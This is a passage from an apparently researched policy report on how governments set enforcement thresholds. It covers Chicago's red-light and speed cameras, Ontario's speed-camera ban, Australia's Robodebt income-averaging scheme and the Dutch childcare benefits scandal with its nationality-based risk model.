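In 2017 Chicago gave up revenue by raising the grace period for drivers who enter an intersection after the light turns red from 0.1 to 0.3 seconds. According to DNAinfo's *Red Light Rules Change As City Relaxes Time Allowed*, city officials estimated that the new rule would have cut the number of tickets in 2016 by 29%, worth about $17 million in fines. The estimate assumes that drivers would not have changed their behaviour.

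More than a quarter of the city's red-light tickets came from a window of two tenths of a second, in which a car at 30 mph travels about 9 feet. The yellow-light formula helps explain this, because a three-second yellow leaves some drivers at the speed limit up to 0.2 seconds late even if they react normally. The old grace period did not cover all of these drivers. The new one does, but it doesn't cover a driver doing 37 mph who is 0.7 seconds late.

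The $17 million a year is more than twice what the 2.9-second rule brought in, so the city was evidently not trying to maximize revenue from every setting. It acted on a recommendation from a Northwestern University research team, and New York and Philadelphia already allowed three tenths of a second. It was also under pressure after a Cook County judge ruled in 2014 that the city's yellow lights were too short to give drivers adequate warning. The next year a candidate for mayor promised to remove every red-light camera, and a few days later Mayor Rahm Emanuel announced that he would remove 50. In the threshold formula, voters had raised β, the share of the harm that the operator bears.

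A disputed grace period was in the news again in November 2026, as Chicago extended camera enforcement to bus and bike lanes, an expansion Talamonti (2026) describes in *Taxpayers fund expanded bike, bus lane enforcement*. A local newspaper had reported that the city's "Smart Streets" cameras gave drivers a one-minute grace period, which Streetsblog Chicago denied in *Don't believe the hype* (2026). In 2014, the inspector general suggested that the city publish its red-light camera settings, and any changes to them, on its website.

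### Lowering the speed-camera threshold

Of all the Chicago changes, the lower speed-camera threshold of 2021 has the clearest connection to a revenue goal, because it was part of a budget. The Truth About Cars' *Driving Dystopia* (2021) noted that the city was trying to close a $1.2 billion deficit. Mayor Lori Lightfoot gave safety as the reason. Her policy chief told ProPublica that traffic deaths had been "at epidemic levels", and deaths did rise from 118 in 2019 to 151 in 2020.

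The deficit and the deaths were both urgent by the time Lightfoot proposed the change, so its timing does not show which mattered more. The evidence available for the lower threshold is a little more informative. In 2022 there was a revenue projection but no extensive analysis of the safety benefits, and the research that officials cited in the threshold's defence used data from before it took effect. The Active Transportation Alliance, a road safety group that supports camera enforcement, at first suspected that the proposal was more about revenue because it came in the budget, but by 2022 the group wanted to keep the lower threshold.

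The early results were mixed. City officials told ProPublica that average speeds past the cameras had dropped by about 1 mph and that fewer drivers were going 11 mph or more over the limit. Axios' *Speed camera data offers mixed picture* (2022) reports that crashes fell by 12.7% near the cameras after the change, compared with 8.2% across the city, but that fatal crashes rose by 114% near the cameras and by 44% elsewhere. Neither comparison is strong enough to credit or blame the new threshold, because the pandemic had disrupted traffic throughout and fatal crashes near cameras are so few that a handful can change the percentage a lot.

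Chicago issued more than 2.34 million speed-camera tickets in the first full year, roughly 400% more than in a comparable pre-pandemic year, according to a WBEZ analysis summarised in Planetizen's *Did Chicago's Speed Cameras Improve Safety?*. A $35 ticket rises to $85 if the driver pays late. Almost half of the tickets issued to low-income residents incur late penalties, compared with 17% for upper-income residents, so the same setting does more harm to low-income drivers.

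How many tickets drivers get also depends on where they drive. In 2020, before the change, one camera on a four-lane road in a mostly Black neighbourhood issued 22,389 tickets for going at least 11 mph over the limit, while another on a two-lane road beside a park in a whiter, richer area issued five. Both roads had a 30 mph limit. Alderman Anthony Beale, who led an attempt to repeal the lower threshold, told the council in July 2022 that most of the income came from "the Black and Brown community", as Block Club Chicago (2022) reported.

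The lower threshold stayed in place, but tickets fell for three years in a row until the city added 50 cameras in 2025, according to Rossi (2026) in *Chicago speed cameras ticket drivers every 48 seconds*, written for Illinois Policy, a think tank critical of the cameras. That year the city issued 529,529 tickets for 6 to 10 mph over the limit and 123,786 for higher speeds, so about four in five tickets were for speeds that mostly went unticketed under the old threshold. Revenue rose by $4.6 million, although the city had projected $11.4 million. As in Říčany, drivers seem to have adjusted, which improves safety but reduces revenue for a budget that relies on fines.

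### Contracts and reviewers

Vendors paid a flat fee per camera earn more when a city installs more cameras. Redflex received $3,250 to $5,000 a month for each system and $126 million from Chicago over ten years. In 2014 a federal grand jury indicted a former city official, Redflex's former chief executive and a third person. Prosecutors alleged that Redflex had given the official $570,000 in cash and other benefits, and that in return he helped the company win, keep and expand its contracts. The charges concerned who ran the cameras and how many there were, not the trigger speed or the yellow-light standard.

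Illinois Policy's *Red-light cameras take another $500M from Illinois drivers in 5 years* describes a suburban official who allegedly promised to increase both the number of active cameras and the number of tickets. The former mayor of another suburb, Oakbrook Terrace, pleaded guilty in 2022 to renewing a camera contract in return for cash from a former investor in the vendor SafeSpeed. The cameras there issued $9.3 million in tickets in two years.

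An official could increase the number of tickets without changing the cameras by having reviewers approve more of the potential violations. ABC7 Chicago's *Chicago-area towns make millions from red light cameras* found that in Hillside, another Chicago suburb, one former police officer reviews all the footage and sends on 40% of potential violations as tickets. If that reviewer sent on 50%, the number of tickets would rise by a quarter. There is no evidence that anyone in Hillside has done this. Such a shift would be harder in Chicago, which has two separate reviews, because both would have to become less strict.

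### What yellow lights and cameras do to crashes

A longer yellow would reduce violations without any tickets. Warren told WBEZ that adding one second cuts violations by 50% to 60% and crashes by 35% to 40%. The City of Chicago disagrees, arguing that drivers would soon learn to treat the extra time as more green. It gives no figures, and while some drivers would surely adapt, the objection is weaker for those who were too close to stop. The gain in Chicago would probably be smaller than Warren's estimate, though, because the formula calls for adding at most 0.7 seconds on a level 30 mph street.

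The city compares crashes in 2005 and 2022 within 250 feet of intersections that now have red-light cameras. Right-angle crashes, the kind most likely to kill or seriously injure, fell by 45%. Crashes with injuries fell by 59% and rear-end crashes by 30%. These figures probably overstate the cameras' effect, because the comparison has no control group and spans 17 years in which cars and roads also changed. The city also says it chose sites with high crash rates, although a 2013 audit could not confirm this. Crashes tend to fall anyway at sites chosen after an unusually high number of them. A 2017 Northwestern University study also found fewer right-angle crashes after the cameras were installed.

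The evidence on speed cameras is better because researchers compared crashes with the number expected without the cameras. Stacey Sutton and Nebiyou Tilahun of the University of Illinois Chicago found 15% fewer crashes causing death or severe injury than expected over three years. At 16 of the 101 sites, however, crashes were markedly higher than expected. In an earlier comparison, in Streetsblog Chicago's *Study* (2021), fatal and serious crashes rose by 1% near speed cameras between 2012–13 and 2017–18, compared with 19% across the city.

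The Illinois researchers also found "little relationship" between the number of tickets a camera issued and its effect on safety, according to Tucker's *UIC Study Shows Little Relationship Between Chicago Speed Cameras' Safety Impact*. An operator therefore cannot cite a rise in tickets as proof that a stricter setting is making the road safer. The finding does not mean that the cameras fail, because a camera that deters nearly everyone issues few tickets.

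### Ontario's ban on speed cameras

The Canadian province of Ontario banned municipal speed cameras altogether from 14 November 2025. In the Government of Ontario's *Ontario Protecting Taxpayers by Banning Municipal Speed Cameras* (2025), Premier Doug Ford accused municipalities of using the cameras as a "cash grab". The legislature passed the ban by 69 votes to 41 on 30 October, after the government had limited debate and public consultation, according to CP24's *Ford government passes bill banning municipal speed cameras in Ontario* (2025).

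Ontario's case against speed cameras rests mostly on how many tickets they issue and how much money they raise. The Government of Ontario's *Replacing speed cameras with traffic-calming measures* lists $7 million in revenue from a single Toronto camera and 30,000 tickets in three weeks in the city of Vaughan. These figures do not show that a camera ticketed the wrong people or that an operator changed a setting for money. The province also argues that a ticket arriving weeks later does not stop anyone from speeding at the time. It promised municipalities $210 million for alternatives such as speed bumps, roundabouts and more police enforcement.

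Speeds rose after the cameras were turned off. The City of Toronto's *Safety Impacts of Cancellation of the ASE Program* (2026) compares speeds at 104 former camera sites before and after the ban. The share of vehicles going at least 11 km/h over the limit rose from 2.0% to 8.1%, and speeds increased at 101 of the sites, according to The Canadian Press' *Speeding spiked in Toronto after province pulled speed cameras* (2026). City staff used camera data for the earlier figures and three-day speed studies for the later ones, but they compared the two methods and found a difference of less than 1 km/h, which is far too small to explain the rise.

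The data on deaths are much less conclusive. Toronto had 25 fatal collisions in the six months from December 2025, compared with between 16 and 25 in the same months of the previous four years. Only two of the 25 happened within 100 metres of a former camera site. City staff concluded that they needed more time to judge. In November 2026 Mayor Olivia Chow said the streets had become "significantly" more dangerous (Choghri, 2026, *Toronto streets 'significantly' more dangerous one year after speed camera ban*). The speed data support her claim, but the fatal collisions in the June figures were too few to support it.

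Toronto also had a financial interest in its cameras, which paid for school crossing guards, at $31.2 million, and 18 traffic police officers. The council asked the province to replace the funds. Because of that interest, evidence from outside the city government is useful. Researchers from the Hospital for Sick Children and Toronto Metropolitan University studied City of Toronto data from 204 camera sites between 2020 and 2022 and found that the cameras cut the share of speeding vehicles by 45%. In Ottawa, compliance with the speed limit at the original pilot sites rose from 16% to 87% over four years with cameras, but five months after the ban city staff found that speeding had increased again, according to Global News.

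## Removing the human check: Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services removed most of the human review from its benefit checks in a scheme that became known as Robodebt, whereas Chicago kept two human reviews between its red-light cameras and the fine. From 2015, the department compared the earnings welfare recipients had declared with those their employers had reported to the tax office. If the two differed and the recipient could not explain why, the department calculated a debt from an average of the year's income. In November 2019, it stopped raising debts based solely on this averaging.

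The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, reconstructed how this happened from internal emails, draft budget papers and the evidence of 115 witnesses. The Department of Human Services operated the scheme, and the Department of Social Services was responsible for benefits policy and law. All sums below are in Australian dollars.

### From an officer's inquiry to an automatic debt

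Human Services had matched its records with the tax office's for years before Robodebt, but a mismatch only started an inquiry. The commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes the older process. Each year officers selected about 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read the file and contacted the recipient. If that did not settle the matter, the officer required the employer to report what it had paid and when. The department could raise a debt only after these checks.

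Robodebt changed five settings of this process.

| Setting | Older process | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for a debt | Pay details from the recipient or employer | The tax office's income figure, unless the recipient disproved it |
| Who had to find the evidence | The officer, who could compel employers to answer | The recipient |
| Averaging of income | Seldom, usually with the recipient's agreement | Automatic if the recipient gave no details that the department accepted |
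| Contact with staff | An officer on every case | As little as possible, with most cases handled online |
| Years examined | One at a time | Several at once, going back about five years |

The number of cases rose too. The first budget measure covered 866,857 mismatches from three financial years, or about 289,000 a year, more than 14 times the 20,000 that officers used to review. The older process had worked like the top-*k* systems described earlier, with *k* at 20,000, so the increase greatly lowered the threshold. The extra cases were weaker because officers had already reviewed the 20,000 most promising files for each of those years, and the commission thought these had probably yielded most of the money.

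Averaging was part of Robodebt's design from the start. The idea for the scheme came from the compliance branch of Human Services, which proposed averaging in a minute in June 2014. The department created Robodebt by changing the older matching process, and the government then extended it. A budget update in 2015 added two more financial years, and another in 2016 added three. In September 2016 the department moved from a trial of its online system with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week, which started as many cases each week as its officers had once reviewed in a year.

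### How averaging creates a debt

Australian law bases a person's benefit on what they earn in each fortnight, so that people get help in the fortnights when they earn little or nothing. The tax office's income figure covered a whole year, or whatever period the employer had entered. Robodebt divided it evenly among the fortnights in that period.

Under an invented rule, a benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar a person earns above $150 a fortnight. A woman earns $26,000 in the first half of the year, at $2,000 a fortnight, then loses her job and claims benefit for the second half. She earns nothing while on benefit, so she is entitled to all of it and owes nothing. Averaging spreads the $26,000 over the year's 26 fortnights, or $1,000 in each. That is $850 above the limit, so the system calculates that she was overpaid $425 a fortnight, a debt of $5,525 over her 13 fortnights on benefit.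 Robodebt could also add a 10% penalty, for a total of $6,077.50.

The error arises because employers did not have to report dates of work more precisely than the financial year. If her employer had reported exactly when she worked, the system would have spread her income over those 13 fortnights and found no debt. Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earned the same amount every fortnight, so the older process could use it when the recipient confirmed a steady income.

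Averaging can also miss real overpayments. Under the same invented rule, a person on benefits all year who alternates between earning $300 one fortnight and nothing the next should have their benefit reduced by $75 every second fortnight. Their average income is $150 a fortnight, so the system would calculate no overpayment.

Human Services knew early on that the method was unreliable. In 2014 it compared averaged debts with manual calculations and found that just over 95% differed, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). The department therefore had good reason to expect most averaged debts to be wrong, although the figure includes debts that were wrong only in amount, so it does not show how many people owed nothing. People with irregular work were most exposed. An expert who reported to the commission pointed out on Austaxpolicy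 that students were especially likely to be affected, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

### Silence as proof

Officials defended averaging as a "last resort" that applied only when people had failed to provide better information. The department's pilots in May and June 2015 weaken that defence, because about 60% of the 2,600 recipients did not respond, far more than the budget had assumed. The commission's report, quoted in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, concluded that at full scale about 60% of cases could be expected to end in debts that were probably inaccurate. Staff drafted a brief on the pilot for the head of the department, but a manager stopped it from going to her.

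The actual share was higher. By 27 January 2017 the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

Many people had not ignored the department. It wrote to former recipients at addresses that could be several years old, or through online accounts they no longer checked. The department deliberately left the compliance division's phone number out of the letters so that people would have to respond online. Some logged in and confirmed that the annual income figure was correct, without any warning that the system would average it and charge them. Others could not get payslips because the employer had closed or refused to help. The department's website had told recipients to keep payslips for six months, but the department was now asking about periods up to five years earlier.

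The burden of proof and the averaging rule made each other worse. When a recipient couldn't produce old payslips, Robodebt averaged their income and treated the result as evidence of a debt. The harm would have been limited if officers had obtained the missing records from employers, or had averaged income only after the recipient agreed that it was steady.

It also made the scheme's error rate hard to judge. About 80% of the letters sent in the second half of 2016 led to a debt after review, and critics called the other 20% an error rate. The Mandarin's *Centrelink's debt recovery system* reported that the Commonwealth Ombudsman, whose office investigates complaints about government, disagreed, because the first letter only asked for information and about the same share of cases had led to no debt under the manual process. He was right that a request for information is not a false accusation,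 but the figure is weak evidence of accuracy either way, because the 80% included everyone the system had charged for failing to answer, whether or not they owed anything.

In early 2017, after weeks of bad press, the minister, Alan Tudge, brought back a manual step before the system could calculate a debt by averaging. Under the revised scheme, about 48% of people who received a first letter ended up with no debt, up from 20%. The increase suggests that the earlier version had charged many people wrongly, although the department changed other parts of the process at the same time.

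Between 52% and 66% of debts still involved averaging over the next three financial years. A reviewer can catch only the errors that the rules allow them to look for, so adding one does little good if they have to accept the average too. In January 2017, a worker at Centrelink, the department's benefits service, told a journalist and the minister's office that officers were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence that recipients or employers had already supplied.

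### The savings in the budget

The government announced the scheme in the May 2015 budget as part of a package to reduce fraud and recover debts. It expected the package to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly by matching income records. SBS's *Welfare fraud crackdown to net $1.7bn* reported that the money would pay for new government policies, so the government had committed the savings before the department had recovered them.

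The ANAO, Australia's national auditor, found that the Department of Human Services received $290.5 million in extra funding for a group of compliance measures. In return, the department promised to improve the budget by $2.1 billion, or about seven dollars for each dollar it received.

Many documents give money as the reason for Robodebt, but nobody has found one that does so for most changes to camera settings in Chicago. In 2014 the compliance branch proposed averaging while under growing pressure to increase the volume of its work. The minute sent to the Minister for Social Services, Scott Morrison, in February 2015 came with an estimate of $1.2 billion in savings. The commission concluded that the projected savings were a "fundamental driver" of the decision to put the measure in the budget before anyone had tested it properly. It also found that Kathryn Campbell, who headed Human Services,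 knew that the government could not achieve those savings without averaging.

Ministers talked constantly about both saving money and pursuing welfare fraud, so the two motives are hard to separate. Morrison had promised to be a "strong welfare cop". But the commission heard that fraud was a tiny part of the welfare system, and most of the savings were supposed to come from ordinary mistakes in declared income. A minister worried only about fraud would have had little reason to check 866,857 mismatches.

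Later expansions raised the total savings budgeted from Robodebt between 2014–15 and 2021–22 to $4.772 billion. The scheme delivered an estimated $406 million, less than 9% of that sum. It cost $971 million to run, suspend and wind back, which left the government about $565 million worse off.

The government therefore lost money, but the gain on paper came first and was enough to influence decisions. In December 2016, while newspapers were running many stories about false debts, the government approved a further extension whose forecast savings contributed significantly to its plan for a balanced budget.

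### Why nobody stopped it

Robodebt's savings targets pushed the department to be stricter and also made the scheme harder to reverse. The government had already committed the expected proceeds in its budget, so an official who proposed going back to manual reviews would also have been proposing a budget shortfall.

Karen Harfield, the general manager for compliance at Human Services, testified that by about September 2016 she knew the department was averaging the income of more people than it had first intended. She said senior staff resisted an overhaul because budget targets required more interventions, according to The New Daily (2022). The commission similarly found that when the system launched in 2016, the focus on savings and numbers meant "it was never an option to stop". The commission accepted that Tudge, who made smaller changes to the process in 2017, believed the Cabinet's decision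 bound him to keep averaging, but said he could still have investigated the problem and raised it with senior colleagues.

Managers measured success by the number of reviews staff completed and the savings recorded, and false debts counted toward both. In 2016 ministers received reports of record numbers of reviews, with no mention of the faults staff had been describing for months.

How far this pressure reached individual workers is less certain. YourLifeChoices' *Robo-debt whistleblowers lift the lid on the controversial scheme* reports claims by whistleblowers, including a compliance officer employed through an outside contractor, that they had to finish three reviews a day and 15 a week, and that managers publicly shamed those who fell short. The department denied that staff had to complete a set number and said that the figures on an office whiteboard were not debt targets. The commission's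 findings about pressure from senior management make the whistleblowers' account more plausible but do not confirm the numbers they gave.

Only the private debt collectors had contingent pay in the strict sense, because Human Services paid them a commission on the money they recovered. They did not decide who owed money, and the department designed and closely managed the recovery process. The commissions may help explain how hard the collectors pursued people, but not why so many of the debts were false.

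The plan to save on staff also failed. So many people needed help that the department had to hire short-term workers and, from 2018, staff from labour-hire companies. The commission listed this as one reason the promised savings could not be achieved, along with overestimates of the number and size of debts. Much of the department's later spending went on dealing with people who had received letters, whereas money spent on officers at the start would have gone toward checking debts.

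Meanwhile, the government made the consequences of a debt harsher. A 2016 law removed the six-year limit on recovering welfare debts and let the department stop some debtors from leaving the country. In 2018 the department began charging interest on more of the debts. That June the next minister, Michael Keenan, approved travel bans for people with Robodebt debts and wrote, "We can go harder with this measure."

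### The legal warnings

Lawyers told the government that averaging was legally doubtful before the scheme existed, and they went on telling it for five years.

| Date | Warning | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at Social Services advised that averaged debts might not be consistent with the law | Human Services took the references to averaging out of its proposal |
| March 2017 | A tribunal ruled that averaged tax data could not prove a debt | The department did not appeal and kept averaging |
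| August 2018 | The law firm Clayton Utz advised in a draft that the practice was not permissible | Social Services paid the bill but never had the advice finalised |
| March 2019 | Government solicitors found no legal basis for the debt in a court case | The department asked for the Solicitor-General's opinion, which took six months |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that averaged data alone could not establish a debt | The government stopped relying on it in November |

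The first warning mattered most because the government could have acted on it with little loss. Social Services said that averaging would require new legislation, which would have had to change retrospectively the basis on which people had received benefits years before. According to The New Daily (2022), Morrison later conceded that the government wanted to balance the budget and faced a hostile Senate. The proposal that went to a Cabinet committee in March 2015 did not mention averaging. It stated that the department would not change how it assessed income or calculated overpayments, and that no legislation was necessary.

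That statement made this a quiet change as this report uses the term, because it hid the new setting from the ministers who had to approve it. The department repeated the claim to its own staff in January 2017. Officers had occasionally averaged income before with the recipient's agreement, which made the claim superficially plausible, but applying the method automatically to anyone who failed to reply was a very different practice.

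The Ombudsman's inquiry in early 2017 was the best chance to expose the problem. Social Services first withheld its 2014 legal advice. When the Ombudsman's office pressed for it, officials sent it but falsely claimed that Human Services had since changed the process to meet the lawyers' concerns. They also supplied a new internal opinion that supported averaging as a last resort but cited no law or earlier case. The acting ombudsman's report, *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), criticised how Human Services had introduced the scheme but accepted that its rules reflected the legislation. Ministers then cited the report for two years as proof that Robodebt was lawful.

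### What the tribunal could not change

People could challenge a debt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviewed government decisions. In several cases its members set debts aside because averaging could not show what a person had earned in a given fortnight. On 8 March 2017 one member, the legal scholar Terry Carney, told the department to recalculate a debt from fortnightly pay records, essentially as it had under the older process. The department had the legal power to obtain those records.

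Human Services followed such orders for the person who had appealed and went on averaging for everyone else. It argued that not every tribunal member agreed with the reasoning. It could have appealed for a clear ruling, but that would also have brought the question into public view. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so other recipients and even other members could not easily find out about them. The department did not tell the tribunal about them either.

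Each appeal therefore corrected only one debt and left the setting unchanged. The overturn rate could not have shown the scale of the problem, because few people could work out from their notice how the department had calculated the debt, and the rest had little basis for contesting it.

Two Federal Court cases forced the government to act. Madeleine Masterton brought the first. The department recalculated her debt soon after she filed, and later reduced it to zero in the hope of ending the case without a ruling. Deanna Amato brought the second, which ended in a settlement and a court declaration that averaged tax data was not enough to establish a debt. On 19 November 2019, shortly before the settlement became formal, the government announced that it would no longer raise debts based solely on averaged data. The whole scheme closed on 30 June 2020.

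### How many people, and how much money

The government agreed in 2020 to refund $746 million to about 381,000 people and to cancel unpaid debts. The commission put the debts written off at $1.751 billion. University of Sydney (2023) gives 794,000 debts against about 526,000 people, while a Senate committee's report, *Accountability and justice*, puts the number of people at roughly 433,000. The 381,000 figure is lower than both because it counts only people who had paid something. The government cancelled averaged debts without working out what each person really owed, so none of these totals shows how many people owed nothing.

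In 2017, Centrelink took $11,500 without warning from the bank account of Felicity de Somerville, a mother in Melbourne, according to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’: robodebt victim’s despair* (2026). The harm was not only financial. The mothers of two young men who had died by suicide gave evidence to the commission, which was confident that other suicides were also linked to the scheme.

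Compensation came separately from the refunds. BTW Media reports that the first class action settled in November 2020 for $112 million, including legal costs. Many people shared that money, and Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* found that 54% of recipients got less than $300 and a quarter got less than $50. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further $475 million in compensation to settle a second class action, which relied on evidence the royal commission had uncovered.

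### The corruption findings of 2026

The royal commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) in a sealed chapter of its report. They were five public servants and Morrison, by then a former prime minister, according to Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*. NACC (2026) published its findings on 11 March 2026.

It found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled officials at Social Services in 2015 while they were preparing the proposal for Cabinet. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. Neither finding involved taking money from the scheme. It found that the other four, including Morrison, had not engaged in corrupt conduct. The royal commission had judged that Morrison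 allowed Cabinet to be misled by failing to ask an obvious question, but that judgment requires much less than a finding of corrupt conduct.

Neither Withnell nor Wilson will be prosecuted. Key admissions they made to the investigators are not admissible in a criminal trial, and the NACC concluded that the remaining evidence was not enough to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. The NACC made no new recommendations because the government had already carried out the royal commission's proposals on budget papers and on cooperation with the Ombudsman. One of the commission's budget proposals was that departments should document the assumptions and data behind any savings they promise from compliance work. If Human Services had done this in 2015, it would have had to explain why it expected most people to reply.

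## Lowering the standard of proof: the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Unlike the Australian government, which took officers out of its benefit checks, the Dutch government paid for about 100 more. The extra staff did little to protect parents who claimed childcare allowance. From February 2014, officials could stop a payment with less proof, and under a rule dating from 2009, a small error could cost a family a whole year's allowance.

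The operator was the Benefits department of the Dutch tax administration, which is part of the finance ministry. The Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment set childcare policy and held the budget. Much of the evidence about their decisions comes from *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a House of Representatives inquiry that questioned ministers and senior officials under oath. In January 2021, the government resigned over the report's findings.

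### How a small shortfall became a large debt

Childcare allowance covers part of the cost of registered childcare. The poorest families can receive up to 96% of their costs and the richest families 33.3%, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). The department pays in advance and works out later what the family was entitled to. Until 2011 its computer system was so inadequate that it sometimes did this five years after paying.

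If a parent had not paid all of their own share, or had left a signature off a form, the department set the allowance for the whole year at zero and demanded all of it back. Officials called this the "all or nothing" approach.

A hypothetical family had childcare costs of €12,000 and an allowance of 96%, or €11,520. The parents should have paid the remaining €480 but paid only €180, so the childcare provider received €11,700. If the department had based the allowance on that amount, the family would have been entitled to €11,232 and owed €288. Under the all-or-nothing rule it owed the full €11,520, which is 40 times as much. A family on the highest income with the same costs and shortfall would have owed €3,996, so the rule hit the poorest families hardest.

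No law required the department to set the allowance at zero when parents had paid no contribution. In 2009 it asked the State Advocate, the government's lawyer, whether it could do so. He advised a reduced allowance instead, based on an individual assessment, but called the strict reading "arguable". The department chose the strict reading because it believed it was dealing with fraud. It did not put the decision to ministers, but it sought the approval of the courts, and the Council of State, the highest administrative court, sided with it. The department later also applied the rule to administrative errors.

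The rulings then made the rule hard to drop. In December 2012 Frans Weekers, the junior finance minister responsible for allowances, agreed to ask one group of parents only for the contributions they had not paid. Within days the Council of State upheld full repayment in a related case, and by February his officials had persuaded him to demand it from these parents too. The law professors Marseille and Zijlstra advised the inquiry on whether the courts would have accepted a milder rule. Marseille was convinced that they would have if the department had adopted one at the start, while Zijlstra thought it possible but unlikely. The Council of State changed its position on 23 October 2019, two weeks after ministers had decided to make repayments proportionate.

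### What the risk model did

The department started using a risk classification model in 2013 to choose which applications its staff should check. The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) explains how the model worked in its 2020 report on the department's use of nationality, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*.

Staff trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications. The resulting scorecard gave points for several dozen indicators, such as the distance between a family's home and its childcare. Each month the model added up the points for every new or amended application and gave it a risk score between 0 and 1. The more an application resembled the incorrect examples, the higher it scored.

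According to one account of the threshold, staff checked the 100 highest-scoring applications each month. According to another, they checked practically every application that scored above 0.8, then the highest-scoring ones below it. At 100 a month, the model would have selected about 1,200 applications a year for checking, in a scheme that served some 583,000 households. The scandal affected tens of thousands of parents, so if that limit was typical, the model cannot have selected most of them.

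A high score could delay a payment, and the department usually asked the parent for documents. The person checking the application could not see which indicators had raised the score.

One indicator in the model was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. On the scorecard for May 2018, being non-Dutch or having no recorded nationality apparently added 8 points, while being Dutch subtracted 1. The department's director told the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, that this alone could not produce a high score. Nationality is relevant to eligibility because foreign parents must live in the country lawfully, but the model had no indicator for lawful residence. The authority concluded that the department could have used less intrusive data and that the indicator was unlawful and discriminatory.

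The authority could document the use of the nationality indicator only from March 2016 to October 2018. The tax administration said it had used nationality since 2013, but nobody had documented the earlier rounds of training. The administration dropped the indicator when a new round showed that nationality no longer helped to predict errors. Dropping it is the best-documented change to the model, and money does not seem to have played a part in that decision.

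The model treated anyone with Dutch citizenship as Dutch, whatever other nationality they had, although press accounts often connect it with dual nationality. NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020) reported that the system still listed more than 1.4 million people with a second nationality in May 2018, and that this affected their chances of getting an allowance. The department had no need for that information and broke the law by keeping it.

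Second nationalities mattered in fraud investigations, where staff looked them up by hand and also singled out whole nationalities. According to Amnesty International, one tip about 120 to 150 Ghanaians led to an investigation of all 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality. The data protection authority found this use of nationality discriminatory too.

The model could also change without anyone deciding to make it stricter. *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems*, by Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe, describes a monitoring list of people whom the tax administration suspected of fraud or gross negligence. Any new signal about a person on the list led to a manual check. Until 2019, the tax administration also used the list to train and test its risk models. People under suspicion were therefore checked more often, and those checks could raise further suspicion. People stayed on the list for 4.8 years on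 average.

The all-or-nothing rule may have had a similar effect. If staff count an application with a missing signature as incorrect, a model trained on their decisions will flag families likely to leave out a signature.

Most of the documented tightening was in the rules around the model. Some changes to the model itself may have gone undocumented because the 2020 parliamentary inquiry did not cover risk profiles.

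### A €25 million business case

In the spring of 2013, Dutch media reported that a Bulgarian gang had used fake addresses to claim housing and healthcare allowances. The department that paid these allowances also paid childcare benefits, which were not involved in the "Bulgarian fraud". Weekers told the department's staff "enough is enough" when he visited them that June.

In May, a senior official at Social Affairs had already urged Peter Veld, the head of the tax administration, to spend part of a €157 million enforcement budget on checking allowances. The ministry suggested a business case to show how the spending would pay for itself.

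The finance ministry had the plan ready by the end of the summer. It gave the tax administration €25 million a year for extra monitoring, of which €16.5 million came from the childcare budget at Social Affairs. The department had to recoup the full €25 million every year by making fewer incorrect payments. It used the money to hire the equivalent of 100 full-time staff from April 2014. Gerard Blankestijn, who then ran the department, testified that the ministries wanted their money back and that he accounted for it in his regular progress reports.

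This was a savings target, but a much less demanding one than Robodebt's, because the Dutch department only had to break even. The sum was also small compared with spending on childcare allowance, which the government had recently tried to limit to €2.5 billion a year.

The department gained staff during deep spending cuts. Veld told the inquiry that he preferred to fund extra work by raising revenue, not by dismissing employees. There is no sign that anyone's pay depended on the results.

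The all-or-nothing rule made the target easier to reach. A target of €25 million shared among 100 staff is €250,000 each. To save that much in a year, an employee would need 22 cases like the invented family's if they refused the entire allowance, but 868 if they corrected only the €288 error. The rule made no difference where the applicant had no right to any allowance, for example because they did not live in the Netherlands.

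The planned measures of success did not distinguish correct refusals from wrongful ones. In its plan, *Businesscase Intensivering Toezicht Toeslagen*, the Dutch tax administration (Belastingdienst) proposed to monitor the number of fines and said it could account for the total paid out under each allowance. That total falls by the same amount whether the administration refuses a fraudster or an honest parent.

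### Reasonable doubt and the 80/20 assumption

In August 2013 senior tax officials set up a team known as the CAF to tackle organisers of large-scale fraud, including childcare providers. The CAF investigated a provider and made a recommendation, but it could not stop allowances itself. The Benefits department could then stop payments to all the provider's customers from a future date. Parents had until that date to prove their entitlement, which required many documents. The department had decided in 2013 to check these documents with zero tolerance and not to send reminders.

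In February 2014 the managers overseeing this work lowered the standard of proof for stopping an allowance from serious doubt about a claim to reasonable doubt. Neither standard has a number attached, so nobody can calculate the size of the change. Blankestijn testified that staff were under great pressure to tackle fraud and that he believed fraud was very widespread at the time.

The same managers made the CAF's files a source for risk selection, the process of choosing whom to check. The CAF also sometimes looked up the risk scores of people involved in a new tip. An official could therefore have mistaken a CAF file and a high risk score for two independent reasons to suspect someone, when one had contributed to the other.

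They also discussed the innocent parents among a suspect provider's customers. Hans Blokpoel, who led the CAF's work, described a typical group as 80% "bad" and 20% "good", and Veld still accepted the approach. Blokpoel later testified that the figures were an assumption based on no particular evidence, and that he had meant them as a warning.

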